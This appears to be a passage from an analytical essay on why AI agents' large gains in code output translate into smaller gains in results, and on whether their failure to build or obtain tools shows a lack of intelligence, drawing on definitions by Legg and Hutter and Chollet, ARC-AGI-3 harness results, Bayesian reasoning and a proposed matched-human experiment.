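The argument for *missing infrastructure* as the cause is that software could do much of what reviewers now do. Automated tests can catch errors, a gradual release can limit a fault to a few users at first, and a quick way to undo a change limits the damage. Google Cloud, which sells such infrastructure, says the bottleneck in its own software development moved to the people who review, test and integrate the code, and argues that better prompts and faster models won't fix that.

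*Slow reorganisation* has happened with earlier technology. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data to study American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Those that adopted industrial AI became less productive and less profitable at first, and gained only later. The losses were concentrated among older businesses, which presumably had more established routines to change. A software company may likewise need years to change who approves what, although factories are very different from software teams and these systems were not language-model agents. In the GitHub study, the gain in releases built up gradually after adoption, which fits slow reorganisation but would also happen if a release takes months to prepare.

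The best evidence for *unreliable output* is the rise in revisions. If agents produced more changes of the same quality, the changes would wait longer in the queue, but reviewers would have no reason to send back a larger share of them. Revisions could also have risen because developers check an agent's code less carefully before submitting it, or because reviewers are stricter when they suspect that AI wrote it. Companies' review of agents' code is weak evidence of unreliability, since they reviewed their employees' code long before agents existed.

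Whether an agent is reliable enough to work without review also depends on the infrastructure around it. Suppose that at one company a review costs $100 of an engineer's time and catches 80% of faulty changes, and a fault that reaches customers costs $5,000. The review pays for itself if more than 2.5% of changes are faulty, because 0.025 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $100. At a second company, which detects and undoes faults fast enough that each costs only $500, the threshold is 25%. The same agent, with 10% of its changes faulty, would need review at the first company but not at the second.

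The refund bug shows the same overlap. A reviewer who knows the UTC rule would catch the mistake, but that check would be unnecessary if the agent's standing instructions included the rule or if the model asked about time zones. We can't tell from the mistake alone whether the infrastructure or the model is to blame.

Experiments could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time:

- **Infrastructure.** A company could keep the same model and give a random half of its teams better tests and a quicker way to undo changes. If those teams soon released more without more faults, missing infrastructure had been holding them back.
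- **Reorganisation.** Researchers could follow teams whose model and tools stay the same for a year or two. If releases kept rising, the teams were still learning how to use what they had. New companies, with no old routines to change, should also do better than established ones from the start.
- **Reliability.** Reviewers could examine changes without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote them, and record the serious faults. If the agent's changes had no more faults than the employees', extra scrutiny would be hard to justify. Giving some teams a better model and changing nothing else would test whether review time falls as mistakes become rarer.

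The existing studies don't do this. On GitHub, developers received better models and harnesses while also learning to use them. Opus 4.5's effect on commits shows that a better model helps people produce more code, but not that it shortens reviews. The experiment on reorganisation would also be hard to run, because few teams would agree to keep an old model for a year.

The companies that build the models probably have the fewest of these obstacles, since they have the newest agents, strong engineering and strong reasons to reorganise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most recent evidence from such a company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.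 METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

A doubling is much less than the eightfold rise in merged code, so here too a large gain in code became a smaller gain in results. But it is well above the 30% rise in releases on GitHub, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the gain came from better models and how much from the way Anthropic uses them.

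## Does a lack of tooling show a lack of intelligence?

Some people think agents' modest output proves that the models aren't very intelligent. Their argument is short:

1. A capable agent would have built or obtained the tools it needs.
2. Today's agents haven't done so.
3. So today's agents aren't capable.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its two premises. The premise that agents haven't equipped themselves is partly out of date. In tests, agents have written search tools, memory systems and whole harnesses, though people told them to and gave them a score to aim at. But agents at work still seldom improve their own set-up unless someone asks, and they hardly ever obtain new accounts properly, so a weaker version of the premise holds.

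It is harder to say whether a capable agent would have done better, partly because the answer depends on what "capable" means. A good accountant whose employer refuses to buy accounting software will work without it, and that doesn't make the accountant stupid.

### What counts as intelligence?

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

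Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula is a definition rather than a practical test.

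The definition doesn't restrict how the agent works internally, so a harness can count as part of the agent. Legg and Hutter describe a game that rewards the agent whenever it switches between "up" and "down". An agent can learn to alternate only if it takes its previous action into account, so one whose record is long enough to include that action is more intelligent by this definition. A harness that saves more history would likewise make an agent more intelligent without any change to the model. A missing permission, however, belongs to the environment, and a person in the same position would lack it too.

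Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects that skill alone proves little, because developers can "buy" it with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline,

intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and *experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* measures how far the final tasks go beyond the ones the system practised on.

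Suppose two agents become equally good at using a company's unusual project tracker after the same ten examples. One began with a connector that an engineer had written for that tracker, and the other with only a command line. The agent with the command line is more intelligent by Chollet's measure, because it reached the same skill with less help at the start. So starting without tools doesn't count against an agent's intelligence, but remaining unskilled after plenty of experience does.

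Chollet also distinguishes the process of intelligence from its products. A chess program is a product of its programmers' intelligence, and a harness that engineers wrote is likewise mostly evidence about the engineers' intelligence.

These definitions can give opposite verdicts on the same agent. For example, an agent with hundreds of ready-made tools may achieve many goals but learn slowly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance can be so broad that existing systems already meet them, while Chollet's may be so narrow that its tests measure skill at one kind of puzzle. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. In disputes about tooling, "capable" usually means something practical, such as able to do a competent remote employee's job for several months.

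Even with an agreed definition, a failure can have causes other than a lack of ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and psychology between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when something prompts it to use that knowledge. For example, infants stare for longer at a puppet show when an object in it floats in the air, as if surprised. They know that things fall, and may drop their favourite toys only because they can't control their hands well.

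A similar test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Signing doesn't require a vocal tract, so his failure to learn grammar made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

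An agent without a mailbox may be like the infant or like Nim. Nobody can tell which until someone supplies the mailbox.

### The model or the whole agent?

A model can't build anything without a harness. So the claim that a capable agent would have equipped itself with tools can only apply to a model that already has a harness, and that harness may prevent the model from doing so.

ARC-AGI-3, which is based on Chollet's ideas, tests agents on unfamiliar games. The score for each level is calculated by dividing the number of actions a person needs by the number the agent needs and squaring the result, with a cap slightly above the human level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person therefore gets 25%. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test appeared in March 2026. The official ranking gave every model the same instructions and allowed no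 custom harness, because its organisers wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who build harnesses.

With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness evidently contained its builders' understanding of the first game.

But a harness can also help without containing any answers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. In September, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, compared two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, while the alternative also preserves the model's reasoning.

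| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is only half right to credit the 99.9% to the harness, because the harness kept the model's own reasoning. A person playing a new game also remembers why they made their last move. If they forgot everything between moves except a few notes, they would probably play worse, but we wouldn't conclude that they had become less intelligent.

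The choice of harness still affects the ranking. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% when its reasoning was kept but 70.3% with notes only. Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

Which score to use depends on the decision. A company that wants to outsource its bookkeeping should judge the whole agent, since that is what it will pay for. Someone who wants to know whether better tooling would help should judge the model in several harnesses, including one that preserves its memory. People go wrong when they observe a whole agent in a restrictive harness and conclude that the model lacks intelligence.

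### When does absence count as evidence?

An agent's failure to make its own tools is evidence that it lacks intelligence only if a capable agent in the same position would probably have made some. Making tools requires opportunity, authority, a reason to make them and lasting memory.

An agent has the *opportunity* if it can run code and change its own set-up. Some harnesses allow only the first.

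*Authority* means that the agent is allowed to use this opportunity. If a tool needs an account that the agent doesn't have, a capable, well-behaved agent would ask for one and might be refused. Whether agents make sensible requests is therefore more informative than whether they have the accounts. Agents do badly by this standard too, judging by the experiments with incomplete briefs.

The agent also needs a reason to build the tool. If a tool takes 40 minutes to write and saves five minutes per use, the agent breaks even after eight uses. If the job requires only three, building the tool wastes 25 minutes, and a capable agent would do the job by hand. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence. An agent whose only instruction is to fix one bug has little reason to improve the software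 it runs in.

Finally, a tool saves work over many jobs only if the agent has lasting memory. If the harness deletes the agent's files after each session, the eight uses must all fall within one session. If the files survive but the agent forgets they exist, it will write the same tool again. An observer who sees no growing collection of tools might blame the model, even though it may have written a good script every day.

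These conditions often hold within a single ARC-AGI-3 game. The agent can write notes without asking permission, has more levels to play and can carry its notes into them. Although the test gives no explicit instructions, GPT-6 Astra developed a modest but useful tool, its own shorthand for recording the state of a game and planning moves.

### How much should absence change anyone's mind?

Bayes' theorem tells us how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. Let C mean that the agent is capable and N that it has built no tools. Then

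P(C | N) = P(N | C) · P(C) / [P(N | C) · P(C) + P(N | not C) · P(not C)]

Suppose someone starts with even odds, so P(C) = 0.5. The agent has limited access and no instruction to build anything. In that position, a capable agent would have built the tools with probability 0.1 and an incapable one with probability 0.02. The probabilities of seeing no tools are therefore 0.9 and 0.98, and

P(C | N) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.98) = 48%

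The absence of tools has hardly changed anything. Now suppose the agent had full access and clear instructions, so the probabilities of building the tools are 0.8 for a capable agent and 0.05 for an incapable one. Then

P(C | N) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95) = 17%

The same lack of tools is now strong evidence that the agent lacks the capability. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The table also shows what happens if the agent does build the tools.

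| | Limited access, no instructions | Full access, clear instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Capable agent builds tools | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Incapable agent builds tools | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Probability of capability if it builds none | 48% | 17% |
| Probability of capability if it builds them | 83% | 94% |

When an agent has limited access, building a tool raises the probability that it is capable by 33 percentage points, while not building one lowers it by 2. One convincing case of an agent building its own tools unprompted would therefore outweigh many cases of agents that don't.

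But many weak observations can add up. Under limited access, each absence multiplies the odds of capability by 0.9/0.98, or about 0.92. Ten independent absences would lower the probability from 50% to 30%, and about 18 would lower it to 17%. Companies have run agents millions of times, but those runs are far from independent because they involve a few models with similar harnesses and restrictions. If a rule forbids an agent to install software, watching it obey a million times reveals no more than watching it once.

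The probabilities also depend on how developers trained the model. Chollet remarks that we can safely call a person who plays chess well intelligent, because people have to learn chess with their general intelligence. A machine may have learned to play well some other way. Likewise, a model with extensive training in writing harnesses might write a good one without being capable of much else. If an incapable agent with full access would succeed with probability 0.5 rather than 0.05, building the tools would raise the probability that the agent is capable to only 62%, since 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62.

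This limits what we can conclude from the tools agents have built in tests. When given access, instructions and a score, the best agents of late 2026 build tools, so a lack of tools no longer provides strong evidence that those agents lack intelligence. But they mostly built software, the work developers train them for most intensively, so their success is weaker evidence that they could run an office.

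### People inherit most of their tools

Hardly anyone could make a pencil from raw materials. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their success less to individual intelligence than to *cumulative culture*, the stock of tools and know-how that each generation inherits and improves. His examples include European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The explorers were as intelligent as the locals but hadn't inherited their techniques, such as how to make a certain plant safe to eat.

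A lack of tools doesn't show that someone lacks intelligence. An intelligent person alone in a forest would still have no email after 50 years. Chollet similarly notes that people can solve a wider range of problems when they pool their efforts over time or use external resources.

The sceptic can reply that people did invent all these things. But that took thousands of years and depended on inventions outlasting their inventors. Agents have had a few years, and most of what one agent works out disappears from its context when the job ends. But a model learns from a large share of what people have written, and an agent with internet access can download in seconds tools that took decades to develop. Many copies can also work at once. If time and inherited knowledge were all that mattered, agents should be ahead of the explorers.

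The fairest comparison is therefore with a new employee rather than with humanity. New employees use tools that other people invented. They ask for an email account, install the usual programs, find out whom to ask about expenses and perhaps set up a spreadsheet. Most do this within weeks and without much instruction. Agents fall short of this, but new employees also remember what they did the day before and can usually get an account by asking for one.

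People can also easily overrate the employee. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses *anthropofabulation*, Buckner's term for the habit of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. Plenty of competent office workers copy figures by hand for years when a simple formula would do the job, so failing to automate one's own work doesn't prove a lack of intelligence.

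### Would a capable agent need so much training?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, makes a stronger version of the objection, based on learning rather than tools. AI companies pay for practice environments in which models rehearse particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't rehearse every program they might use before they start work. Patel argues that training models this way is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't.

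Patel's best example is robotics. A person with very little training can control today's robots remotely and do useful work with them, but to teach a model to fold laundry, developers have to collect data from a thousand homes. The robot is the same in both cases, so the hardware can't explain the difference.

Patel accepts that for common tools like browsers, it is cheaper to teach a skill once and copy it than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. But he thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. At a dinner, a biologist described having to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that one could easily train a model for that. But laboratories prepare their slides in different ways, and it wouldn't be worth building a training programme for every such task in every laboratory, whereas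 a person can just learn the task.

Patel also rejects the explanation that companies are slow to adopt new technology. Companies hire strangers all the time, even though it is hard to tell who is good. A model that could do the same work should be easier to take on, because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes and every copy would be equally good. In June 2025, Patel blamed fundamental abilities that models lack rather than stodgy managers (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Patel had by then spent probably more than a hundred hours building small tools around language models for the podcast, and still found it hard to get humanlike work out of them. This is one person's experience with older models, but Patel did supply tooling.

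The comparison with hiring leaves out part of the risk. If one employee falls for a trick, the others may not, but a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on all of them. Companies therefore have reason to be cautious however well the agent normally works.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, agrees with Patel that models acquire skills one at a time, but gives a different reason. Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that most jobs leave no record a model could practise on. The internet contains a vast amount of code, but mostly just descriptions of how to negotiate or run a company. If Reed is right, even an excellent learner would need practice environments before its release to make up for the missing data, so the existence of these environments doesn't prove that models learn badly.

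This weakens Patel's inference from what AI companies do, but not the observation that agents learn little on the job. They get real practice every day, but most of it doesn't change the model.

In a 2025 discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, jeremyjh wrote that a coding model isn't intelligent because it doesn't learn from the countless mistakes its user corrects. Another commenter replied that this confuses intelligence with memory, since a person with damaged short-term memory can still reason. Both have a point, because such a person might solve a hard problem in an afternoon but couldn't take over a department. If "capable" means able to do an employee's job for months, it doesn't matter whether we call the missing part intelligence or memory.

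It does affect the remedy. Saved notes and preserved reasoning come from the harness, and on ARC-AGI-3 they closed most of the gap within a game. The same test is also evidence that models can learn new things quickly. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This doesn't refute Patel, because developers may have trained the model on similar games, and a game is much shorter than a job. But it suggests that agents are weaker at keeping and building on what they learn over weeks than at learning itself.

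Some of Patel's readers also objected that models would look nearly useless for programming if nobody had built coding agents, and that building good ones took serious engineering. Other professions may not have equivalent tools yet. Patel could answer that a human programmer doesn't need anyone to build them a Claude Code. Still, poor results in a field without good tooling aren't enough to judge how good the model is.

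Patel expects human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years, with partial versions arriving earlier. Patel also admits that in 2020 a model like Gemini 3 would have looked certain to automate half of all knowledge work. It didn't, and Patel concluded that such work requires more than people had realised. That conclusion is reasonable, but it makes it hard to say in advance what would count as success.

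### What "it only lacks tools" predicts

People who think an agent lacks only tools should also predict that supplying them will close the gap between its work and a competent person's. If the gap remains, that suggests the agent also lacks some ability, as Nim the chimpanzee seemed to when lessons in sign language didn't teach him to form sentences.

Suppose an agent that lacked only tools would fail at a project 20% of the time once well equipped, and an agent that also lacks something else would fail 90% of the time. If the two explanations start out equally likely, one failure by the equipped agent lowers the probability that it lacked only tools from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. Well-equipped agents failed at about five in six of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so for work of that kind, the prediction that tools would be enough was wrong as of July 2026.

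The prediction matched the results better on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra lacked memory there, and preserving its reasoning raised its score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort. But on AutomationBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed about six in seven tasks even with much easier tools.

People who blame an agent's failures on missing tools can always name another one. If the agent fails to manage a mailbox, they can ask for a better mail program, then a longer memory, then a colleague who explains the company's habits. Some of these requests will be justified. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank which found that incidental demands of a task can hide what a model can do. But if no set of tools would ever count as complete, no result could count against the claim that missing tools are to blame. People who make this claim should therefore say beforehand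 which tools would be enough and how much of the gap those tools would close.

The tools also mustn't contain the answer, so a fair tool has to work on tasks its makers haven't seen. The hand-made harness that took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game closed the gap there, but only because its builders already understood the game.

Many people hold the more modest view that better tools would help agents a lot. This could be true even if agents also lack judgement, and the experiments with different harnesses support it. But it doesn't imply that today's models could do a whole job.

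### A test with matched humans

To tell whether an agent lacks intelligence or only tools, we still need to know how well a competent person would do in its position. Gwern made this comparison as a thought experiment by imagining an assistant who can be reached only by email. Firestone recommends making it in real experiments, by giving people the machine's limits and seeing whether they begin to behave like the machine.

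Zhou and Firestone studied patterns that look meaningless to people but that image-recognition systems confidently label as, for example, a crossword puzzle. The systems had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the systems more often than chance, so some of the systems' strange answers came from the limited choice.

A test for agents could use a few weeks of real office work and four rules:

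- **Access.** The person gets the same accounts, permissions and approval rules as the agent, and can install or request tools in the same way.
- **Brief.** The person comes from outside the company and receives the same documents, with no chats over lunch.
- **Memory.** Nobody can erase a person's memory, so a relay of people does the job. Each works for one session and leaves notes for the next, who knows nothing else about it. Six people in two-hour shifts could cover an 11.5-hour project.
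- **Judging.** The judges don't know who did the work, and they record any tools that the person or agent built or asked for.

A separate group of people should do the same jobs under normal conditions, with their memories intact and colleagues to ask. This shows whether people can do the work at all and how much the restrictions reduce performance. If that group succeeds, the results could be read as follows.

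| People with the agent's limits | Agent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | The limits are enough to prevent the work |
| Succeed | Fail | The agent lacks something that people have |
| Fail | Succeed | The agent copes better with the limits |
| Succeed | Succeed | The agent can do the work as it is |

If both fail, the agent may have further weaknesses that the limits hide. The researchers would then have to relax one limit at a time, for example by letting both keep their memories, and see who improves.

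The test would also provide measurements to replace the invented numbers in the Bayesian example. If three out of 20 competent people built a tool under the agent's limits, the estimated probability that a capable worker would build one under those limits would be about 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 38%. Testing older models that clearly can't do the job could give the same probability for incapable agents.

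Some differences would remain. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people get tired, unlike algorithms, and that people can't set aside what they already know. An outsider would have years of experience of how offices work, while the agent would have read far more. Agents also work faster, so the researchers should report results for equal time and for equal cost.

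Chollet would add that the comparison should measure learning as well as final quality. The researchers would choose a standard that both the agent and the relay can reach, such as a week of correspondence that needs no corrections, and count how many corrected examples each needs to reach it. If the agent needs 500 and the relay needs 20, the agent learns less efficiently, even if its emails end up equally good.
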